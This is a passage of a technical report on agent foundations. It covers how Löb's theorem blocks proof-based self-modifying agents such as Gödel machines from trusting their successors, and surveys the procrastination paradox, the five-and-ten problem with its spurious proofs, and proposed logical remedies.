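To trust its successor's proofs, an agent must be able to conclude that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem does not allow this when both agents use the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle when agents use expected utilities, so it does not depend on all-or-nothing goals.

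This obstacle depends on formal proof, and Yudkowsky says first-order logic, which these agents use, is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. But the agent needs step 4 to reason about a program, and logic is well suited to that. Fallenstein and Soares expect advanced systems to use some form of logic whenever they require very high confidence about a future version's code. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still describe Löb's theorem as a source of serious obstacles to tiling for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion.

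### A Gödel machine with a faster proof searcher

The Gödel machine seems likely to face the same problem, since it rewrites itself only after proving a target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose default action is to remain a Gödel machine. They argue that, under this interpretation, it runs into the Löbian obstacle when it evaluates becoming another Gödel machine with the same theory.

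A machine with time to test 1,000 more candidate rewrites could test 2,000 if it switched to a proof searcher that used the same theory but worked twice as fast. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine may easily prove that doubling the speed of one of its searcher's subroutines is worthwhile. The natural argument is that testing another 1,000 candidates can only help, because the new searcher will install a rewrite only after proving it is an improvement.

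This argument needs step 4 because the extra tests are harmless only if the improvements the new searcher proves are real. The present machine could check the extra 1,000 candidates itself, but that would use up the time the faster searcher was supposed to save.

The Löbian obstacle concerns how the machine could find a proof of the target theorem. Schmidhuber replies that such a proof already covers all later rewrites, but this does not remove the difficulty of finding one.

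### Does comparing new with old avoid the obstacle?

A participant in the discussion *AI reflection problem* observed that the Gödel machine avoids some of these difficulties because its target theorem compares the new design with the old one. The suggester-verifier agent may have a simple default action, such as doing nothing, whose value does not depend on any theory. The Gödel machine's alternative to a rewrite is to keep running a proof searcher that uses T, so if T is unsound, the machine may make bad rewrites whether or not it adopts the new design.

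In some cases, this means that the machine does not need to settle whether T is sound. Let B be the utility that the machine's present software would earn without any later rewrites, and let X be the total effect of the rewrites that its searcher will approve later. The machine may not know X, or even whether X is positive. Suppose it considers a change to its problem solver that adds 5 units of utility and does not affect which rewrites the searcher approves, when it approves them or what they achieve. The comparison is

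(B + 5 + X) − (B + X) = 5

The unknown X cancels out, so the machine can prove the change is beneficial without proving anything about how good its later rewrites will be.

The faster searcher is different because it will test candidates that the old searcher would never have reached and install some rewrites earlier. The machine has to prove that the total effect of these differences is positive. Comparing the new searcher with the old one does not help with that, because this effect appears on only one side of the comparison.

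The doubt can also affect how the machine values its present software. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine needs an upper limit on what that software might achieve. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an inconsistent theory can prove anything, so the present searcher might find a faulty proof and install the best possible program by luck. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule this out. They conclude that it could not prove any action to be strictly better than its default.

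That conclusion applies only to rewrites for which the lucky accident would add different amounts to the two sides. In the example above, it would add the same amount to both. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which uses ≥ in place of >, would not remove the problem, because the machine would still need to show that the lucky program was no better than the proposed one.

### Proving that two searchers are equivalent

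The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested a related way around this problem on a mailing list several years before the LessWrong discussion. An AI could prove that its new theorem prover proves exactly the same statements as its old one, without proving that any of those statements are true. If both provers list the theorems of T, even in different orders, T can often prove that the lists contain the same statements.

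A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the AI also needs to justify its decision rule. Knowing that two provers agree does not by itself show that acting on their proofs is good. The AI could get further if it were allowed to take any action it could prove good *on the assumption that T is consistent*. It might then approve a successor that uses the same prover, but not one that uses the same decision rule.

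The new rule amounts to using a stronger theory, T plus the axiom "T is consistent". This axiom helps the AI trust a successor that reasons in T. But the obstacle returns if the successor has the same rule, because it then uses the stronger theory too, and by Gödel's theorem that theory cannot prove its own consistency.

Another participant asked why consistency should matter, since a machine that maximises expected utility only needs to show that a change is good on average. If the new searcher's theory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inconsistent, for example, the machine could multiply the expected damage by 0.001. The reply was that a Gödel machine averages over possible states of the environment but does not assign probabilities to mathematical facts, such as whether a theory is consistent. The machine therefore needs either a proof of consistency or some new method of estimating the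 probability that the theory is consistent.

### The asymmetry between editing and building

The participant who pointed out the advantage of comparing new with old did not think it solved the problem. They said it would lead to a "weird asymmetry" between the agents a Gödel machine was willing to turn itself into and those it was willing to replace itself with by any other means.

Suppose the parcel robot is a Gödel machine and has to equip a second warehouse. It can install a simple machine that sorts 40 parcels an hour and never changes, or it can build a copy of itself that would start at the same rate and probably improve. To prove that the copy is at least as good as the simple machine, the robot has to show that the copy will not approve a disastrous rewrite. The doubt about T now affects only the copy, so it does not cancel out of the comparison, and the robot may have to choose the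 simple machine.

The robot in the first warehouse keeps running the same program that it cannot justify installing in the second. It may even edit that program, provided the edit leaves the searcher's later decisions unchanged. It has no better reason to trust its own searcher than the copy's, and it keeps its own only because the target theorem uses the current software as the baseline.

This inconsistency would matter less if a machine improved itself only through small edits. But Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system may switch to a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers, in which no single program corresponds to the original agent. A rule that treats edits and newly built machines differently is a poor basis for deciding whether to make such a change.

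### Rewrites that a machine can still justify

Löb's theorem rules out the intuitive justification for a new proof searcher, which is that its changes will be good because it will prove them good first. A Gödel machine can still prove that some rewrites are useful without relying on its successor's proofs.

The clearest examples involve a successor that does not search for proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial problem solver has a long set-up phase that earns no reward, even though repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward. A short proof may show that the machine should interrupt the set-up phase and start pressing the lever.

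Suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and can earn at most 1 unit per cycle. The lever-pressing program would start earning after 10 cycles and earn 990 in total. If the present software needs at least 50 more cycles before it can earn anything or install another program, continuing to run it yields at most 950. That limit holds even if an inconsistent theory leads the searcher to install the perfect program by accident. The target theorem is therefore provable, which is another exception to Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion about strict improvements.

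A participant in *AI reflection problem* noted that a machine in this position never upgrades its prover. It immediately adopts the best strategy, which here requires no further reasoning.

The same participant proposed a design with a fixed program, M, that searches for proofs and a separate program, O, that acts in the world. M replaces O whenever it proves that another program would achieve a higher expected utility. M could find many easy ways to speed up O without proving anything about its own soundness. The obstacle would return if M were to install a version of O that used proofs in the same theory to rewrite itself, because M would first have to prove that O's proofs are sound. Giving O a weaker theory can avoid this, but each further rewrite of that kind would weaken the theory again.

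A machine can also fail to improve for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. The participant suggested that in complicated environments the best strategy might be uncomputable, or the machine's axioms might be too weak to prove it was best. Since the target theorem compares a rewrite with everything the present searcher might find later, either problem could keep the search going forever. The participant thought it more useful to ask whether a Gödel machine would make even one self-improvement in such an environment, but could not answer this.

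## Which paradoxes arise when an agent reasons about its own decisions?

The Löbian obstacle stops a proof-based agent from approving successors that would serve it well. A designer could let the agent trust its successors' proofs anyway, but such an agent can put off a task forever. Even without that trust, an agent choosing between two options can prove, in a sound theory, that it will get less utility if it takes the better one. The proof is valid because the agent acts on it and takes the worse option, so the "if" condition is never met.

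### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox in a 2013 technical report. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares give, an agent has to press a button at some point, and it does not matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

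1. If the agent leaves the button now, its successor will either press it or find a proof that leaving it again is fine, because a later successor will press it.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Either way, some successor will press the button, so the agent can leave it now.

The agent doesn't press the button. Its successor is in the same position and reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses it.

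The formal version uses the suggester-verifier agent with pressing as its default action. Write 1 for pressing and 0 for leaving the button. Pressing has the highest possible value, so EU(1) = 1. The value of leaving the button depends on the successor's action, a′, so EU(0) = EU(a′). To justify leaving the button, the suggester has to prove the target theorem EU(0) ≥ 1:

1. The successor's code guarantees that a′ is 1 or that the successor has proved EU(a′) ≥ 1.
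2. If a′ is 1, then EU(a′) = 1.
3. **If the successor has proved EU(a′) ≥ 1, then EU(a′) ≥ 1.**
4. So EU(a′) ≥ 1 in both cases, and EU(0) ≥ 1.

The conclusion is false, because an agent that never presses the button achieves nothing. The equation EU(0) = EU(a′) holds despite the mistake, because when a′ = 0 it reduces to EU(0) = EU(0), which is true for any value of EU(0).

An agent that uses ZFC cannot take step 3, because of the Löbian obstacle. Its suggester finds no proof that leaving the button is as good as pressing it, so the agent falls back on its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. If ZFC is consistent, no suggester could find a valid proof of this kind. If one did, the agent would leave the button at every step, and ZFC could prove this by following the program. ZFC would then have proved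 both that some successor presses the button and that none does.

In other situations, an agent would be right to make the inference in step 3. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may act once it has verified a statement A. Designers could also let it act on "A is provable", but it still could not act if it had proved only "A is true or A is provable". Weaver considers this paradoxical because the machine ought to be able to act in either case. Yet the agent at the button can prove a statement of this form by reading its successor's code: if it leaves the button unpressed, either a successor will press it or there is a proof that one will.

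### Deadlines, discounting and waiting

The argument for leaving the button unpressed resembles an induction with no base case. A participant in the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* made this comparison for an endless line of agents, each of which considers the next agent's theory sound. Every agent passes the task on, and nothing establishes that any of them will do it. With a deadline, the last agent would have nobody to pass the task to, so it would press the button. A deadline works only if the agents' theories are sound, which rules out any theory that proves its own soundness.

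Discounting also helps in this example. With γ = 0.9, leaving the button for later is worth at most 0.9 and pressing it now is worth 1, so the agent should press it immediately. But designers may not want an agent that cares less about the distant future. Another participant asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

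Discounting may not prevent procrastination if waiting increases the reward. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but has a fixed maintenance cost. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent never uses the reservoir. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each step of waiting still multiplies the reservoir's discounted value by 1.8, before the maintenance cost. This procrastination doesn't require trust in future proofs, but it cannot happen if utility has an upper limit that the agent can reach.

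Some participants doubted that the button example mattered, since real agents do not have infinitely many successors. One reply was that people immediately see that someone has to press the button, so a theory of reasoning that doesn't account for this is incomplete. Fallenstein and Soares take the paradox seriously for a more practical reason, which is that the informal argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, and versions of it have exposed faults in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, including one that uses probabilities.

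The choice of default action matters too. The ZFC agent is safe because it presses the button when it finds no proof, whereas a Gödel machine keeps searching. The following argument is original to this report. Suppose a Gödel machine has unlimited time, does not discount and can press the button only by running a rewrite. Its target theorem requires pressing now to be *strictly* better than searching on. If the machine could prove this now, it could presumably prove it later too. Searching on would then lead it to press the button anyway, so pressing now would be no better. A sound theory therefore never proves the target theorem, and the machine never presses the button. Schmidhuber's relaxed version, with ≥ in place of >, avoids this because no alternative can be worth more than 1.

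### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this choice to show how hard it can be for an agent to reason about actions it will not take.

If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 can work out from its code that it will take the $10, it assigns a probability of 0 to taking the $5. It then has to divide 0 by 0 to find the expected utility of taking the $5. Ordinary logic gives no useful answer either, because an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent takes the $10, the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $1 million" is true.

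Demski and Garrabrant's agent bases its decision on statements like these. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

*If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y.*

If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, since the $10 bill is worth more. But consider the sentence S:

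*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

The agent can reason about S as follows:

1. Suppose the theory proves S and the search finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10.
4. The theory can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if the theory proves S, then S".
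5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves S.

If the search runs long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. This is a *spurious proof*, which makes the better option look worse only because the agent will not take it.

Here S is true and the theory can be sound, unlike in the procrastination paradox, where the agent trusts a proof of something false. The error is in the decision rule, which treats "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" as a prediction of what the agent would get by taking the $10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the rule amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". An agent should not follow such a rule, because a proof that it will do something is not a reason to do it.

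*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that step 4 of the argument may confuse the claim that the theory proves S with the claim that a particular search finds the proof. A search with a time limit could miss a proof that exists. Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length can solve this problem if the limit is high enough.

A proof search with no limit can also produce a spurious proof that makes itself true. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a case in updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action that would have seemed wisest before the agent knew what situation it was in. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and if the proof is valid and its if-then statements rank some action best, the agent takes that action. The program looks only for a proof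 that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets *at most* 5. If such a proof exists, the program will find it and the agent will take action 1, which makes the statement true because the agent takes no other action. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof exists, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

Slepnev's example shows that an agent cannot safely accept advice just because it comes with a valid proof, since the statement proved also has to be a good reason for acting. The example does not show that an ordinary search would go wrong, because Slepnev's program is deliberately malicious.

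### Defences against spurious proofs

An agent could examine the shortest proofs first and take whichever action comes out better. Demski and Garrabrant note that this works in the simple case, because there are very short proofs that each bill pays its face value. But if the world performs a long calculation before paying out the $10, a spurious proof that skips the calculation may be shorter than a non-spurious proof, which has to include it. Slepnev makes the same point about an agent that first examines the actions likely to have short proofs. If the calculation ended with a payment of $0 instead of $10, a spurious proof could lead the agent to the right action, and a test of its choices would not reveal the fault.

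Uncertainty about the agent's own behaviour does not reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It expects to go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. It therefore thinks going right would be terrible and keeps going left. Demski and colleagues let an agent calculate the expected utility of "I do this" as it would for any other uncertain statement, but this relies on the agent not already knowing the details of its own policy.

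An agent cannot observe the results of actions it does not take, a problem described in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Designers can address this by making the agent sometimes try an action at random, at moments it cannot predict. But an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that was a random experiment, but would not hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

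Slepnev proposed a logical defence called *playing chicken*. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. This breaks the argument at step 2. The theory can no longer show that a proof of S would lead the agent to take the $5, because the agent might first find a proof that it won't take the $5, or that it won't take the $10, and act against it. To rule that out, the theory would have to prove its own consistency. If the theory is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, since taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false.

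Casper points out that willingness to defy such proofs can lead to another failure, the *troll bridge* problem. An agent can swim across a river for a utility of 0 or cross a bridge for a utility of 1. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, that is, without believing that crossing has positive expected value. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose it can prove that if it crosses, the troll will blow up the bridge.
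2. If it crosses anyway, its theory must be inconsistent, because it has acted against its own proof.
3. An inconsistent theory is a bad reason for crossing, so the troll will blow up the bridge.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it swims, even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.0001. Casper describes a remedy that lets the agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed differ from what it can deduce by assuming that it crosses.

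People have no trouble with the five-and-ten problem because they see it from the outside. They picture the world with a gap where the agent's action goes and fill the gap with each action in turn. Designers can give the agent the same picture as a function, with U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10. The function doesn't mention the agent's code, so the agent cannot use Löb's theorem to prove that U(10) is 0. The suggester-verifier agent evaluates actions this way. But the designers have to decide which parts of the world depend on the action, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. If the world contains a copy of the agent, for example, the designers have to decide whether changing the agent's action also changes the copy's.

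Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents avoid the 5-and-10 problem because they do not compare actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, explains that such an agent relies only on a proof about the action it then takes, so the "if" part of the proven statement is true. The same reasoning protects an agent that accepts any action worth at least $7. If it took the $5 because it had proved "if I take the $5, I get at least $7", the theory would have proved something false.

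Fallenstein finds that the problem also arises for a *meliorizer*, an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another action is better. Such an agent doesn't have to prove that an action is the best one available, which few real agents could do. Suppose the fallback is to take the $10. The agent might prove that if it takes the $5 it gets 5, and that if it takes the $10 it gets 1. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 true because the agent never takes the $10.

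### The Gödel machine's target theorem

A Gödel machine looks like a meliorizer because it also needs a proof that an action beats its fallback. Whether it can make the same mistake depends on what its target theorem means. Schmidhuber does not discuss spurious proofs, and Fallenstein's note does not discuss Gödel machines, so the rest of this analysis is this report's own.

Suppose the target theorem consisted of two if-then statements: if the switchbit is 1 at time t₁, the machine's utility will be m, and if it is 0, the utility will be n, with m greater than n. The machine would then be a meliorizer and have the same weakness. It would set the switchbit to 1 after finding the proof, so the statement about 0 would be true for any n because its condition would be false.

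Schmidhuber's formula instead *substitutes* a 1 or a 0 for the switchbit in the memory at t₁. The utility function has a value for every possible memory, including memories that never occur. The value with the switchbit at 0 depends on what the hardware would do if it started from that memory. Setting the real switchbit to 1 does not change this value, so the machine can't make a false target theorem true just by acting on it. This is the same defence as treating the action as set from outside, and it blocks the five-and-ten argument at step 3.

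The defence works only if the axioms cover hypothetical memories. Schmidhuber's sample axiom about the instruction pointer covers only the machine's actual memory, s(t), so axioms of that kind do not cover a memory that differs from s(t₁) in one bit. Designers would have to state the hardware rules for every possible memory and define expected utility by running those rules forward. If they defined it by conditioning on the machine's real history, the version that never occurs could have probability 0, and the calculation would again require dividing 0 by 0.

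Self-fulfilling proofs can also return through the environment, because the formula changes the machine's switchbit but uses the same Env(t₁) on both sides. Suppose two parcel robots run identical Gödel machine software, receive identical inputs and share a conveyor belt that works only when both use the same sorting routine. Each sorts 40 parcels an hour. A proposed rewrite would reduce this to 10 and delete the proof searcher, so a robot could not change back. The target theorem for this rewrite can still be provable:

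1. Suppose one robot proves the target theorem. The other runs the same software on the same inputs, so it finds the same proof, and both set their switchbits to 1.
2. At t₁, the environment of each robot therefore contains another robot that is switching permanently to the slow routine.
3. With its own switchbit at 1, a robot will sort 10 parcels an hour. With it at 0, the routines will not match and the belt will stop, at least until the robot adopts the slow routine later.
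4. Switching now is therefore better, and the target theorem is true.

The theory can prove that finding a proof of the target theorem would make it true. By Löb's theorem, the robots will therefore find a proof if they have enough time to search, and both will switch to the slow routine. Each robot is right that it should switch if the other does, but the proof covers only what happens if one robot changes its decision, and doesn't compare the outcome when both switch with the outcome when both stay as they are.

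## Can a different logic let an agent keep rewriting itself?

Designers who want to keep using formal proof can try to avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving the successor a different theory, or they can accept less than complete trust in the successor's proofs.

### A weaker theory for each successor

The simplest repair starts with ZFC, called T₀, and builds stronger theories from it. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every statement A. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. No theory in this series has an axiom about its own proofs, so the series avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ will prove only true statements, which is the step missing from the argument for building a successor.

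Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists, though set theorists often assume it does.

The agent drops one level with every rewrite. If it starts at T₇, it can justify seven rewrites before reaching T₀, where the argument no longer works. Starting higher only delays this. Designers could combine all the finite levels into one theory above them, but the first successor would still need a particular level, such as the millionth, and would have a finite number of rewrites left. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent and T₀ does not, so an agent at T₀ may have to reject an improvement that its predecessor could have approved.

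The levels cannot form a loop either. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) points out that if each theory in a loop proved the next one consistent, the first could combine those proofs to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

### A sequence with no last theory

The numbering can also go up. Suppose T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, and so on forever. The definition looks circular, because each theory refers to the next. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, that exactly one sequence fits it. Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let N be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent":

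1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves N. Every theory in the sequence includes Peano arithmetic, so each one proves that the next is inconsistent.
2. Each theory also proves that the next is consistent. Each therefore contains a contradiction, and N is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if Peano arithmetic proves N, then N".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves N.

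Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a way to block step 2, which came out of the same workshop. Each theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one conditional axiom:

*If the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can prove, by decoding n, that it is not such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that *no* number encodes such a proof, because that would prove ZFC consistent. It therefore cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, so step 2 fails.

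These theories are consistent if ZFC is:

1. Reason inside ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then encodes a proof of 0 = 1.
2. The condition in Tₙ's axiom is false, so the axiom adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. The theory before it is Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
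3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could check the contradiction and use step 3 to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

If a later theory were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove that it is both consistent and inconsistent, so every theory in the sequence is consistent. The conditional axioms are therefore true, so the theories are also sound.

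### What an agent can do with a proof of consistency

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals that forbid something. Suppose the parcel robot's successor uses Tₙ₊₁ and proves "the robot breaks no parcel at any step". If this were false, the robot would break a parcel at some step. In a computable world, calculating what happens up to that step would give a proof of the breakage in Tₙ₊₁, which would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent. The robot knows that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can conclude that the statement is true.

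The same reasoning covers every statement of the form "for every t, a certain check succeeds", as long as a program can carry out the check. An agent whose goal has this form, such as Fallenstein's example "do not destroy the world", can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Each new version uses a slightly weaker theory than the one before, but all the theories include Peano arithmetic, and from some point on they have the same *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

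Expected utility does not seem to have this form, since it adds up rewards over an endless future. Fallenstein and Soares show that a discounted sum can be rewritten to fit. The agent has to prove that the suggested action is worth at least as much as the default action. That is equivalent to the following claim, for all numbers m and n:

*the action's value over its first m steps + the most it could earn afterwards ≥ the default's value over its first n steps*

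Both sides are finite calculations if the discount factors, their total and the utility at each step are computable fractions. If γ = 0.9 and utility is at most 1 per step, no action can be worth more than 10. Suppose a successor proves that an action worth 0.5 per step is at least as good as a default worth 0.6 per step. The action yields about 4.4 over its first 20 steps, and even the maximum utility at every later step would add only 1.2, for a total of 5.6. The default yields 5.9 in its first 40 steps. A program can find this counterexample, so a consistent theory cannot prove the false claim.

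### How far this kind of trust can go

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft used a similar conditional axiom to let each theory prove the *full* soundness of the next. Those theories are consistent, but Fallenstein notes that they are unsound. For example, they prove that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory. They also allow the procrastination paradox, because each agent can prove that a later one will press the button.

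Logicians had studied such sequences for their own reasons. Łełyk and Walsh credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with proving that there is a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, though Peano arithmetic can never prove that this holds for every theory in such a sequence. They trace the trick of using contradictions in set theory as a condition to Albert Visser, whose theories are also unsound and prove more about the next theory than its consistency.

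Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had earlier shown how far this kind of trust can extend. It is possible to have a computable sequence of theories in which every theory proves only true statements of the form "for every x there is a y", and also proves that the next theory does the same. An example of such a statement is "for every parcel, there is a step at which the robot delivers it". No computable sequence can do this for statements with one more alternation between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every robot, there is a step after which it never breaks a parcel".

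Łełyk and Walsh find that some sequences that are more complicated can go further, depending on how one encodes them. This result does not help a series of programs that each write the next one's code without outside input, because running them would compute the sequence.

### One theory with an unknown number

The same draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff contains a *parametric* construction, in which an agent and its successor can use the same theory. They add a symbol k, which stands for a natural number, but no axiom specifies which one. For every statement A(k), the theory has the axiom

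*If k > 0 and this theory proves A(k), then A(k − 1).*

This theory is consistent, even though it comes close to asserting its own soundness, which would make it inconsistent. The proof takes each value of k in turn. When k is 0, the new axioms require nothing. If all the axioms are true when k is 7, then everything the theory proves is also true when k is 7. When k is 8, the axioms require A(7) for every A(k) that the theory proves, and those statements are already known to be true. The same step leads from any value of k to the next.

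An agent can use this theory by acting only once it has proved that nothing forbidden will happen in the k steps after its action. It can then approve a successor with the same rule:

1. If k is 0, the statement covers no steps and is trivially true.
2. If k is greater than 0, the successor will act only after proving that its own action is safe for k steps. By the new axiom, that action is safe for k − 1 steps.
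3. The agent checks the step in which it installs the successor. That makes k steps in total, which is what it had to prove.

The designers know that the axioms are true for every value of k, so they can conclude that the agents will stay safe for any number of steps. The agents cannot conclude this themselves. They could prove their theory consistent if they knew that k was greater than 0, but they cannot prove that it is.

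The rule passes the button test. When k is 0, "a successor will press the button within k steps" is false, so the agent cannot prove it in this way and has to press the button itself. For the same reason, the rule does not let an agent delegate a task just because a successor will finish it some day. It is also hard to say what an agent that believed statements about k would believe about the world. Weaver remarks that both of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions have a "nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

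### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own proposal changes what an agent must prove before it acts. It adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. An axiom allows the step from A to "A is assertible", but Weaver leaves out the reverse axiom because adopting it would mean accepting every justification at once, including those that depend on that axiom. Weaver also does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not assertible.

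With these rules, a system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line and shows that the axioms are assertible and that anything inferred from assertible statements is also assertible. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system has not proved that its theorems are *true*.

To make this useful, Weaver adds a *box rule*: if an agent may take an action once it has proved a statement, it may also take that action once it has proved that the statement is assertible. Suppose the parcel robot may install a routine once it has proved that the routine never jams. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the robot's own system, and the assistant reports finding one. An ordinary proof-based robot would have to check that proof line by line before acting. Weaver's robot can infer from the report that the statement is assertible,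 and the box rule then lets it install the routine. The rule also lets Weaver's machine act when it has proved only "A is true or A is provable", since A is assertible in both cases.

The rule would be unsafe if false statements could be assertible. Weaver proves that if the starting arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, because Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, yet Weaver's system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

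A successor that takes its own actions is harder to approve than one that only thinks, because the first agent must endorse every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The parcel robot, for example, could replace its proof searcher but not the code that turns proofs into actions. This seems the most practical of Weaver's ideas, but the limit would also have to cover any machine the robot builds, or it could build one without the protected code. The robot also could not repair a mistake in that code.

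Weaver also describes successors that do act. Each agent i must prove that its action makes success assertible "to degree κᵢ", meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on κᵢ times, that the agents will achieve the goal. Each degree is one more than the next:

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, …

Approving a successor adds one layer of assertibility, which makes up for the difference. Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, but any finite number of these equations has a solution, so the system never produces a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

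An agent in this scheme is allowed to activate a successor once it has proved that the successor will act. But that action could be to activate another agent, which activates another, and so on. Every agent in the series can meet the proof requirement even if none of them does the work, so the scheme appears to allow the procrastination paradox.

### Giving up one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem

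Löb's theorem can hold for belief as well as for proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions that are together enough to derive it:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to its own beliefs.
- If it believes A and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A. Logicians call this *positive introspection*.

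The standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the last three conditions, and Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents has to meet the first. Both kinds of logic fail when all four conditions hold. Logics of knowledge have a *truth axiom*, "if the agent knows A, then A". The agent knows this axiom by the third condition, and by Löb's theorem it then knows every statement, including false ones. Logics of belief have an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, and this axiom can be used to prove that it does believe one.

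Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes A only if it seems possible to the agent that it *knows* A. The weaker one requires only that the agent's evidence doesn't rule out that the agent knows A. Neither logic lets the agent infer that all its beliefs amount to knowledge, an inference that would bring back positive introspection. Ahrenbach gives a small model in which the axioms hold and Löb's theorem fails, so the axioms do not imply the theorem.

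Both logics keep the truth axiom, though, and this leaves them open to an older problem called the *knower paradox*. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L":

1. If the agent knew L, then L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know L.
2. That is what L states, so the logic has proved L.
3. The agent knows everything its logic proves, so it knows L, which contradicts step 1.

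Dropping positive introspection does not protect an agent that can consider sentences like L, because this argument does not use that axiom. The argument does depend on the truth axiom, so it does not apply to belief, which can be false.

A proof-based agent could not adopt this repair directly. If a theory with enough arithmetic proves A, it can also verify that proof, and so it proves that it proves A. Provability in such a theory therefore satisfies positive introspection, and an agent that gave up positive introspection would have to base its decisions on some other kind of belief. Ahrenbach does not apply the logics to an agent that rewrites itself.

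### Reflection in a proof assistant

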